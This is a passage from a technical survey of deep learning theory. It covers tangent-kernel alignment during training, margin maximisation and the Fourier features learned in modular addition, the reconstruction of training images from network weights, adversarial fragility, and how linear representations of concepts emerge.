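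To test whether the new kernel was more useful, they trained normally up to a chosen epoch, then replaced the network with its linear approximation around the current weights and continued training. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error of switching at the start. Switching somewhere between epochs 30 and 90, out of 200, matched the fully trained network. Part of this late match follows automatically, because the linear approximation starts from the network's current outputs.

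Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, avoided this problem by discarding those outputs and fitting the kernel from scratch. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in 64,000 synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. For the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, the network's kernel hardly improved. The kernel's test error then fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes until the network had almost fitted its training set.

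Vyas and colleagues concluded that there was no "phase transition" between a fast and a slow stage. On linear axes, steady improvement of this kind looks fast at first and slow later. If the error falls like t^(−0.3), for example, it falls by 19% between epochs 1 and 2, but after epoch 16 it takes until epoch 32 to fall by another 19%. The two groups' measurements are compatible, but the kernel continues to change in useful ways after the first few epochs.

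### Alignment with the labels

A kernel can change without aligning with the labels, so Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, measured alignment directly, using the centred version of A. They trained VGG-19, ResNet-18 and fully connected networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. Alignment rose during training in all three kinds of network.

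In VGG-19, the average eigenvalue of the kernel matrix grew more than a hundredfold by the time training accuracy reached 100%. The largest eigenvalues grew fastest, and the top 40 of 1,000 came to make up over 70% of the total. The effective rank, which is 1,000 if all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is non-zero, fell to less than a tenth of its initial value. The kernel became concentrated in a few directions related to the classes, much as a linear network's kernel gains a strong term along its target.

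The results only partly matched linear theory. Baratin and colleagues also computed each layer's contribution to the kernel. Alignment exceeded 0.5 in several intermediate layers but was lower in the layers closest to the output. They had expected it to rise steadily towards the output and had no explanation for why it did not.

Shan and Bordelon trained ReLU networks of different depths to separate odd from even MNIST digits. The networks started with similar alignment, but the deeper ones ended with more, as the linear formula predicts. Baratin and colleagues also found that alignment increased with depth, and that a higher learning rate strengthened it. When they reduced the learning rate for VGG-19 from 0.01 to 0.003, the lowest effective rank reached during training was about three times as high. The learning-rate result agrees with later edge-of-stability experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

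But alignment does not rise in every network. Shan and Bordelon varied the output scale and learning rate of a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) to make training lazier or richer. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the laziest version showed no significant alignment. Richer versions aligned faster, reached higher alignment and reduced the loss sooner.

Alignment also rises at different speeds for different examples. Baratin and colleagues added 1,000 difficult images to 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits and measured alignment separately on each group. The difficult images were either digits with random labels or handwritten Japanese characters. Alignment rose faster and further on the ordinary digits, and on the Japanese characters it increased later in training. They compared this order to how linear networks learn stronger modes first.

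### Alignment before training

Some alignment exists even in an untrained network. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, split the labels y into components along the eigenvectors v_i of the kernel matrix, with eigenvalues λ_i. Apart from the top few eigenvalues, they found that

(v_i·y)² is roughly proportional to λ_i².

If one eigenvector's eigenvalue is ten times smaller than another's, its squared label component is therefore a hundred times smaller. This pattern appeared in a five-layer convolutional network and in a five-layer fully connected one with 512 units per layer, both on CIFAR-10. It held from the start of training to the end.

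The case of two nearly identical inputs, separated by a small angle θ, partly explains this. One eigenvector is close to (1, −1)/√2, which measures the difference between the two outputs, and its eigenvalue is proportional to θ. If similar inputs have similar labels, the labels differ by at most a multiple of θ, so the squared label component along this eigenvector is at most a multiple of θ². This explains the exponent, but only as an upper bound on the squared label component and only for eigenvectors that come from close pairs.

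The finding is separate from the rise of A during training. The numerator of A is

y^T K y = Σ_i λ_i (v_i·y)²,

so A depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues, to which the pattern does not apply. A can therefore rise while the pattern among the small eigenvalues stays the same.

The pattern helps explain why lazy networks train quickly. Standard bounds allow for the error lying entirely along the slowest eigenvector, but the labels have almost no component there. The initial error also includes the random outputs of the untrained network, and the squared components of this error are roughly proportional to λ_i. The loss after t steps of size η should then be proportional to Σ_i λ_i(1 − ηλ_i)^(2t). Marreddy and Liu found that this formula closely matched the training curve of a convolutional network on 1,000 images, whereas the standard bound stayed almost flat.

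### Kernel specialisation

In a linear network with several outputs, every output's kernel aligns with all the targets together. In a nonlinear network, each kernel can instead align mainly with its own class, which Shan and Bordelon call "kernel specialisation". They measured this by dividing the alignment between output c's kernel and the labels of class d by the average alignment of all the outputs' kernels with those labels. The ratio was highest when c and d matched, both in a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and in a convolutional network on two classes of CIFAR-10.

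The two-layer formula shows why this requires a nonlinearity. Let w_j be the input weights of hidden unit j and v_cj its weight to output c. The gate g_j(x) is 1 if the unit is active on x and 0 otherwise. Then

K_c(x, x') = Σ_j σ(w_j·x)σ(w_j·x') + x·x' Σ_j v_cj² g_j(x)g_j(x').

The first term is the same for every output, as in a linear network, but the gates can give the second term a different shape for each output. For example, a unit that is active only on cats and connects only to the cat output strengthens the second term only in the cat output's kernel, and only for pairs of cats.

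Shan and Bordelon calculated that, for well-separated clusters of inputs, the second term grows about twice as fast along the output's own labels as along those of another class. A unit that is active on one cluster has roughly an even chance of being active on another, so it contributes to growth along the other class's labels only about half the time. Simulation results with ten clusters matched this calculation. On MNIST, too, only the second term specialised.

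The calculation assumes that the gates stay fixed during training. This is plausible for very wide networks whose weights change little, but not for networks that start from small weights, because the weight vectors of their hidden units can change direction a lot before the loss falls.

### Early alignment from small weights

Consider a two-layer ReLU network with one output, where a_j is the output weight of unit j. While the outputs are small, the errors under squared loss are almost equal to the labels, and

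dw_j/dt = a_j D_j and da_j/dt = w_j·D_j,

where D_j is the sum of y_i x_i over the examples on which unit j is active, divided by the total number of examples. In a linear network, every unit has the same D_j, so the first layer turns towards a single direction. ReLU gates give different units different directions.

The gates also weaken the conservation law. For each unit, a_j² − |w_j|² stays constant, as in a linear network. But for two different units j and k, a_j a_k − w_j·w_k is guaranteed to stay constant only while both are active on the same examples. The argument that a linear network's layers move towards rank one therefore applies within a group of units that are active on the same examples, not to the whole layer.

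The earlier two-neuron example, with inputs (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25) both labelled +1, shows the difference. In a linear network, every hidden unit with a positive output weight would turn towards (0, 1), as the neuron active on both inputs did in that example. With ReLU, a unit active on only one input turns towards that input instead.

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved a general version of this result for ReLU and leaky ReLU, under some conditions on the data and starting weights. The hidden units line up with a few fixed directions while their weights are still small, except for units that switch off and a small share that turn very slowly. Each combination of active and inactive examples has at most one such direction. This alignment takes time proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting scale, and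 the scale required does not depend on the network's width.

For deeper networks, Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations*, studied the function

N(θ) = Σ_i y_i f(x_i),

which measures how well the outputs correlate with the labels. While the outputs are small, gradient flow on the loss is almost the same as gradient ascent on N. Kumar and Haupt proved that if the weights of a homogeneous network of degree L > 2 start at a small enough scale δ, they remain small for a time proportional to 1/δ^(L−2). By the end of that time, their direction is close to a KKT point for maximising N among weights of fixed length, or else the weights have shrunk towards zero. The theorem covers linear networks and squared ReLU, but not deep networks with ordinary ReLU, whose gradients jump. In experiments, the hidden weight matrices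 also approached rank one.

The gradient of N is Σ_i y_i ∇f(x_i), and its squared length is y^T K y, where K is the tangent kernel. This is the numerator of A. In a homogeneous network, scaling θ changes the size of the kernel but not its shape. So once the direction of the weights has settled, the kernel's shape has too, even though the loss is still high. This is the first phase of silent alignment. The theorem does not guarantee that A rises, since the size of K also changes, or that the direction stays fixed once the loss starts to fall.

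Early alignment can also prevent a network from fitting its training data. Boursier and Flammarion constructed a simple dataset on which two-layer ReLU networks converge to a loss above the global minimum, even with infinitely many neurons. After the neurons align, none points in the directions needed to reduce the loss further. Chizat and Bach's result for infinitely wide networks relies on neurons covering every direction, and early alignment can destroy this coverage in ReLU networks.

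### Does the final kernel reproduce the network?

Atanasov and colleagues tested silent alignment in a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. Alignment levelled off at about time 50, but the loss and the kernel's size began to change only at about time 300. On new images, kernel regression with the final kernel closely matched the network's outputs, whereas regression with the initial kernel did not. Alignment also preceded the changes in loss and kernel size on 1,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images from two classes.

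They then trained a small Wide ResNet with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images. The kernel again finished aligning before it grew much, and the final kernel's predictions correlated strongly with the network's. This architecture is more realistic, but the training set was very small.

Small starting weights help silent alignment because they let the features change substantially while the loss barely changes. In a homogeneous network of degree L with starting scale σ, the features initially change faster than the loss, each relative to its own size, by a factor of order 1/σ^L. For two layers and σ = 0.1, this factor is about 100. But silent alignment also requires the features to stop changing shape before the loss falls, and uneven data can prevent that.

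Atanasov and colleagues whitened 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to different degrees by raising the singular values of the data matrix to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 turns singular values of 100 and 1 into 10 and 1, and a power near 0 makes them almost equal. For nearly whitened images, alignment quickly reached its final value, and the final kernel's predictions closely matched those of the two-layer ReLU network. For less whitened images, alignment kept changing while the loss fell, and the final kernel's predictions matched the network's less closely. Even then, they matched much better than the initial kernel's predictions did.

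Vyas and colleagues trained a convolutional network on n images, without whitening or small starting weights, and then fitted its final kernel to the same images. The kernel had nearly the same test error as the network over the whole range of n. It performed about as well when they fitted it to n new images, so the match did not depend on reusing the training images. Similar test error does not imply similar predictions, however, because two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different images.

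### Does alignment improve generalisation?

Vyas and colleagues also measured how quickly test error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. If the error is proportional to n^(−p), a larger p means the model gains more from extra data. The last column shows the error after a tenfold increase in n, as a fraction of the error before it.

| Model | Exponent p | Error with ten times the data |
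|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 49% |
| Kernel of an infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 61% |
| Initial kernel of the network | 0.185 | 65% |
| Final kernel after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 79% |
| Final kernel after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 80% |

A kernel learned from a fixed number of images therefore cannot match the network's gains from more data. To match them, the kernel itself must keep improving as the network trains on more images. Vyas and colleagues observed this improvement: when they trained the network on larger sets of images, up to about a million, but always fitted its final kernel to just 500, the kernel's test error kept falling.

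They also varied the network's width. With 4,000 training images, test error first fell as the network widened, then rose towards that of the infinitely wide network, whose kernel stays fixed during training. This is fairly good evidence that changes in the kernel improve generalisation in this setting, but they did not measure A, and width also affects other aspects of training.

The evidence for alignment comes mainly from experiments with noisy labels. When Baratin and colleagues gave some of the training images random labels, VGG-19's test accuracy rose and later fell as the network memorised the noise. When noise was high, alignment tended to peak at the same time as test accuracy. While test accuracy was still rising, the network's kernel aligned much better with the correct labels of test images than with the corrupted training labels. This suggests that the kernel picks up genuine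 patterns before noise, but it does not prove that alignment caused the higher accuracy.

Baratin and colleagues also proposed a measure of a network's complexity. It multiplies the length of each weight update by the square root of the kernel matrix's trace, then sums over training steps. The measure tracked the gap between training and test performance when they varied the network's width or the amount of label noise. But its formula depends on the kernel's size and does not include the labels, so its success provides little evidence about alignment.

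Alignment can also rise when the labels follow no rule. Shan and Bordelon trained two-layer ReLU networks on random inputs with random labels, and the kernel still aligned with the labels, although no classifier could predict the labels of new inputs better than chance. They measured alignment only on the training set and listed this as a limitation. Alignment with the training labels can reflect memorisation rather than a general rule, as in the grokking experiments of Chou and colleagues.

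Some newer studies measure related quantities instead. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues trained image classifiers on either ordinary labels or the outputs of a trained "teacher" network. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, accuracy was 35% with labels and 61% with the teacher's outputs. When data were scarce, training on the teacher's outputs also produced hidden features much more similar to the teacher's than training on labels did. But the teacher's outputs give more information about each image than a label does, which could explain both effects.

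*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* examines how a network's outputs respond to small changes in the input. In a one-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, the gradient of the summed outputs with respect to the input became more similar in direction to the input as test accuracy rose. For two-layer ReLU networks, the paper derives an equation that links this change to the tangent kernel. This similarity measure does not compare the kernel with the labels, so it is at most indirect evidence about kernel alignment.

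None of these experiments measured the tangent kernel of a large language model. The full kernel matrix has one row and one column for every combination of example and output, so even 100 predictions over 50,000 possible tokens would require 25 trillion entries.

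## What do these results explain about the features that trained networks learn?

For a few symmetric tasks, margin maximisation predicts exactly which features a network learns. The same theory partly explains why training images can be recovered from a network's weights, and why accurate networks can be easy to fool. Exact solutions of linear networks also describe how a network learns to represent a concept as a direction in its hidden activation space.

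### Fourier features in modular addition

Networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p often use sines and cosines. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds numbers by combining rotations. This works because, for any frequency k from 1 to p − 1, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) is largest when c is the correct answer.

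In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked why training finds this solution when others also fit the data. They proved that it has the largest margin in a network with one hidden layer, no biases and the activation z². The margin is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score. For inputs a and b, a hidden neuron adds (u_a + v_b)² w_c to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are its weight vectors.

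1. For a single neuron, take the correct answer's score minus the average wrong score, and average this over all pairs (a, b). In terms of the Fourier coefficients of u, v and w, the result is proportional to Σ_j û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), where j runs over the non-zero frequencies.
2. Each term is a product of three weights, as in a three-layer diagonal linear network, so it pays to concentrate on one frequency. If a neuron divides its squared norm equally between two frequencies, each contributes (1/2)^(3/2) = 0.35 of what one frequency could achieve alone, for a total of only 0.71.
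3. Neurons with different frequencies can combine so that every pair has the same margin and all wrong answers have equal scores. The average from step 1 then equals the smallest margin, so no network of the same norm can have a larger one.

Step 3 needs every frequency. For p = 71, a network with a single frequency separates the correct answer from the closest wrong one by 0.004 times the height of its wave. An equal mixture of all 35 distinct frequencies, with the same total height, separates them by 1.01 times that height.

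The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, or eight per frequency, and training on all p² pairs. It therefore explains the features but not why a network trained on some of the pairs generalises to the rest. It also assumes an explicit, vanishingly small penalty on an unusual norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. A neuron's output grows with the cube of its weight vector's length, so the output can be split between two neurons without increasing this norm. With ordinary weight decay, an equal split increases the squared norm by 26%. The theorem describes the global optimum and does not prove that gradient descent finds it.

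To test the prediction, Morwani and colleagues measured the share of each neuron's Fourier power in its strongest frequency. When they trained the quadratic network with the matching penalty, this share rose to almost exactly 1 in every neuron, and the margin approached its predicted maximum. The prediction also held roughly in a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, which the theorem does not cover. There, the shares clustered around 0.9.

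The same method predicts the features for two other tasks. For the parity of k bits among n, with activation z^k, every active neuron ignores the irrelevant bits and gives the k relevant bits weights of equal size. For composing permutations of up to five objects, each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, the counterpart of a frequency for permutation groups. Experiments with a matching penalty agreed with both predictions.

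*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) instead derives Fourier features from the path of training. In a two-layer quadratic network, training moves from one saddle point to the next, and a new Fourier feature emerges at each, much as linear networks learn one mode at a time. This derivation addresses how training reaches these features, which the margin argument leaves open.

### Recovering training images from the weights

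At a KKT point, the weights satisfy θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇f(x_i). In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) started from the trained weights and solved this equation for the training images.

A linear classifier reveals too little for this. In the three-point example, the solution (0.5, 1) is also the support vector machine solution for the single training point (0.4, 0.8). A ReLU network contains more information because different neurons are active on different examples. In a two-layer network, the equation for the input weights of hidden neuron j is

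w_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i g_j(x_i) x_i,

where v_j is its output weight and g_j(x_i) is 1 if the neuron is active on x_i and 0 otherwise. A thousand neurons can thus record a thousand different sums of training examples.

Haim and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer. One network separated odd from even MNIST digits and another separated vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, each with 500 training images. After a million full-batch steps, the training loss was below 10^(−6), and test accuracy was 88.0% on MNIST and 77.6% on CIFAR-10.

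They then started from random candidate images and coefficients and adjusted both to reduce the difference between the two sides of the KKT equation, while penalising negative coefficients and pixel values outside the allowed range. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights, each of which gives one equation, while its training images contain only 1.5 million pixel values.

The method recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but recognisable. The paper shows the best 45 for each network. Good reconstructions came from images at the margin, as the theory predicts, because all other images have coefficient zero in the KKT equation. These reconstructions are good evidence that real networks can come close to satisfying the equation at a loss that training can reach. The method also worked on a non-homogeneous network, with biases in every hidden layer.

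Reconstructing training images this way has clear limits as an attack on privacy. Haim and colleagues made 100 attempts with 1,000 candidates each, then picked the best results by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker would not have. Reconstruction was better when the first layer started with very small weights, and worse with more training images. Convolutional networks were harder to attack.

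*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) studied the method with several classes, weight decay and other loss functions. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such attacks still work only for training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly for simple, fully connected networks. *ImpMIA* applies the KKT conditions to the easier problem of identifying which examples in a given pool were in the training set.

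In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that the equation alone does not determine the training set. If two examples have the same label and activate the same neurons, replacing them with a weighted average and adding their coefficients leaves the sum of gradients unchanged. Splitting an example into two, one on either side of it, can also leave the sum unchanged. For two-layer networks whose training data do not span the input space, these false examples can lie arbitrarily far from the real ones. In experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR images, reconstruction was less accurate when the attacker knew less about the range of the inputs.

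Haim and colleagues obtained better images from networks trained for longer, but Refael and colleagues found that such networks were less vulnerable. These findings need not conflict, because Haim and colleagues gave their method the allowed pixel range, and the theory of Refael and colleagues assumes no knowledge of that range.

### Accurate networks that are easy to fool

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Vardi notes that it is unclear why gradient methods often find networks vulnerable to such examples even when more robust networks exist, and suggests implicit bias as a possible reason.

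A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take 100 perpendicular inputs of length 1, with 50 in each class, and let w₊ and w₋ be the sums of the positive and negative inputs. The ReLU network σ(w₊·x) − σ(w₋·x) gives every training example a margin of 1, and it can do so with a squared weight norm of 28. But moving a positive input by just over 0.1, partly against w₊ and partly along w₋, flips the predicted label. The change has only a small component along each training input, but the effects of all 100 components add up in the output.

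A more robust network has a separate neuron σ(x_i·x − ½) for each training example, with an output weight whose sign matches the label. Moving a training example by less than 0.5 cannot flip its predicted label, because the move can neither switch off the correct neuron nor switch on another. But this network needs a squared norm of about 447 to reach a margin of 1, so the fragile network has a much larger normalised margin in parameter space.

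In 2022, Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved that, in certain settings, every two-layer ReLU network that is a KKT point of the margin problem is vulnerable to small changes in its input, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist.

Spencer Frei and colleagues showed in 2023 that such networks can still generalise well when the data form clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. In the example above, the 100 inputs can stand for the centres of 100 clusters. Random variation within a cluster hardly changes w₊·x or w₋·x, so new examples get the correct label. But a deliberate shift of just over 0.1 can change the label.

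This is consistent with the MNIST experiment of Lyu and Li, in which longer training made a network harder to fool. A growing margin can improve a network's robustness during training and still leave it far less robust than the best network available.

### How concepts become directions

Researchers often look for a concept in a network by fitting a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the concept from hidden activations. A probe is most useful if the concept has the same direction in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved a linear network in which a concept's directions in different contexts gradually align during training.

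Yang and colleagues use data with two binary concepts, such as shape and colour. In the hidden layer, one vector leads from the average red circle to the average red square, and another from the average blue circle to the average blue square. They define "abstraction", α, as the cosine of the angle between these vectors, so α is 1 if shape has the same direction in both colours. α affects how well a probe trained to classify shape in one colour transfers to the other. If a probe trained on red shapes misclassifies 2% of blue ones when α = 1, it misclassifies about 16% when α = 0.5 and the classes are equally far apart.

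The two vectors can be written as s + r and s − r, where s is the part that both colours share and r is the part that reverses. Under the paper's symmetry assumptions, s and r are perpendicular, so

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = |r|²/|s|².

The inputs and the targets have ratios of their own, ν_x and ν_y. The network minimises squared loss with a penalty of strength 1/γ on its output layer, and the theory assumes that this layer is always optimal for the current hidden features. The strength λ of each part in the hidden layer then follows

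dλ/dt = 2γpλ/(1 + γλ)²,

where p is the product of that part's strengths in the inputs and in the targets.

While λ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to p. If the shared part has the larger p, it grows faster and α rises towards 1. Once λ is large, λ² grows only linearly with time, again at a rate proportional to p. The reversing part then catches up until the ratio of the two strengths is √(ν_x ν_y).

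For example, let ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, so that α is 0 in the inputs and 0.6 in the targets. The final ratio is 0.5 and the final α is 0.33 at any starting scale, but the highest α during training depends on the scale. If both parts start at γλ = 0.1, α peaks at 0.65, and if they start at 0.0001, it peaks at 0.996. The time spent close to perfect abstraction also grows with the logarithm of one over the starting scale, so a network can look permanently abstract if training stops early.

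In a balanced network with L weight layers, the final ratio in the last hidden layer is ν_x^(1/L) ν_y^(1−1/L). In the example, α rises from 0.33 with two layers to 0.50 with five, and approaches the target's value of 0.6 as depth increases. Greater depth therefore makes the hidden features more like the targets, as it did the tangent kernel.

Yang and colleagues tested these predictions in small convolutional networks with skip connections, trained on images of coloured shapes. Across 20 random starts, the highest α was lower when the starting weights were larger, and the final α was higher in deeper networks. Within an eight-layer network, it rose from layer to layer. These trends match the theory, but the experiments test only its qualitative predictions.

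The nonlinear networks that the paper analyses have two layers and infinite width. With the S-shaped activation erf, the final α stays close to the linear prediction under suitable settings. With ReLU, the final α depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. For example, if the targets are perfectly abstract, a linear network also ends up perfectly abstract, but under further symmetry assumptions a ReLU network does so only if ν_x is at most 1.

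The paper also proves that applying erf or leaky ReLU to the hidden values cannot make positive abstraction stronger and generally weakens it. Yang and colleagues tested this in two large pretrained models by replacing the GELU activation in a single block with the identity function. In the image model DINOv3, abstraction of shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, abstraction rose for all 18 bilingual concepts, such as the difference between English and Spanish words. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, with an average gain of about one percentage point. These experiments support the result about activations, but they do not show that the models learned these concepts as the linear theory describes.

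### Do margins converge fast enough to matter?

Gradient descent approaches the maximum margin only logarithmically, which is one objection to the margin results. Vardi's survey cites a reply by Ohad Shamir, who proved that a linear classifier can generalise well long before its direction converges. After far fewer steps, it already has a large enough margin on enough of the training examples. A few examples with small margins can keep the smallest margin low without much reducing accuracy on new data.

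This reply concerns generalisation, not which solution a network has reached. The diagonal networks of Moroshko and colleagues, for example, could be far from their limit at any realistic loss. Identifying features from the limit therefore requires separate evidence that training has come close to it. Morwani and colleagues had this evidence because they knew the largest possible margin and could watch their networks approach it. The reconstructed images are less direct evidence that training has come close to the limit.

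### Do larger margins mean better generalisation?

Margins can be a poor guide to test accuracy. In Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment, accuracy fell slightly as the margin grew. In 2019, Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 complexity measures across over 10,000 convolutional networks. Many measures based on weight norms predicted generalisation poorly, and some had the opposite correlation with it from the one expected. Measures of how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights predicted it better.

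Some theorems bound a network's test error in terms of its margin, but Vardi notes that it is unclear how tight these bounds are. They may require far more training data than real networks need.

A partial reply is that the theory compares solutions for one architecture and one training set, whereas these experiments compare networks that differ in many other ways. The margin can determine which features a network learns even if it doesn't predict which networks are more accurate. The modular addition result is useful for explaining features, although it doesn't predict test error. But accepting this reply means giving up much of the original motivation for studying margins, which was to explain generalisation.

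### What about data seen only once?

The margin theorems assume a fixed training set that the network eventually classifies without error. But language models process much of their training text only once, and no model can predict every next word. Suppose a context continues with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" 30% of the time. The loss is lowest when the score for "tea" is higher than the score for "coffee" by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Raising this difference further increases the loss, so there is no reason for the scores to grow without limit.

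This objection is largely correct for pretraining. Some continuations are certain, and their margins could keep growing, much as the separable part of a dataset determines the limiting direction of a linear classifier. But no theorem described here extends this argument to a large language model trained in a single pass.

The results on alignment depend less on this assumption, because silent alignment happens before the network fits its data and the theory of Yang and colleagues allows for noisy targets. These results suggest that next-word prediction can still favour abstract features if the inputs separate the concept clearly enough.

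Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller dataset, may also be closer to the theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models are close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning. If such a model also fits its fine-tuning examples without error, the relevant margin would be the margin for its nearly fixed kernel.

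### The case for and against solvable models

Wendin and Altafini question how much these results explain even about linear networks. In one simulation, a five-layer linear network showed the familiar mode-by-mode learning and layer alignment when training started from small weights. From larger weights, it learned all the modes together, orders of magnitude faster, and its layers showed no clear alignment. Even from small weights, the singular vectors did not align when two singular values were nearly equal.

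They conclude that the usual arguments about implicit regularisation hold "only for a specific area of the state space", which casts doubt on their value as general principles. They also consider it an open question whether any insight into generalisation carries over to nonlinear networks. Their survey covers squared loss, so this doubt applies most directly to alignment and low-rank bias.

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They compare deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, simple systems that physicists solve exactly to gain intuition about complicated ones. For example, they point out that linear networks learn the strongest parts of a task first, much as nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complex ones. Several of them, including Jacot, Atanasov and Kunin, helped develop this theory.

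The paper also acknowledges that networks that are linear in their weights do not learn features and often need more data than real networks. It adds that models that are nonlinear in both weights and inputs each capture only part of what happens in training, and no common framework connects them. Simon and colleagues place both the margin theorems and the work on modular addition in this second group.

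The disagreement is partly about what a simple model is for. Wendin and Altafini ask whether its conclusions hold generally, whereas Simon and colleagues value it mainly as a source of mechanisms to look for elsewhere. To look for them, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes in *Position* that researchers take an idea from a simple model, work out what pattern it predicts in a modern network, and design an experiment to detect that pattern. The paper criticises theory that makes no such predictions, and lists the exact solutions of deep linear networks among its examples of idealised work.

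Max-margin bias is one of the paper's positive examples. The paper predicts that, after training error reaches zero, the normalised margin in the last hidden layer keeps growing and the final classifier turns towards the maximum-margin solution for that layer's features. Its main evidence is Lyu and Li's experiments. Their theorem, however, concerns a margin normalised by all the weights, not the margin in the last hidden layer, so a network could satisfy the theorem without showing the predicted pattern at every stage of training.

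Diaz-Rodriguez also recommends controls in which the idea predicts a different result. A rising margin on its own is weak evidence, because other explanations might predict it too. Gronich and Vardi's comparison of optimisers on MNIST is a stronger test, because the theory correctly predicted which margin each optimiser would favour.
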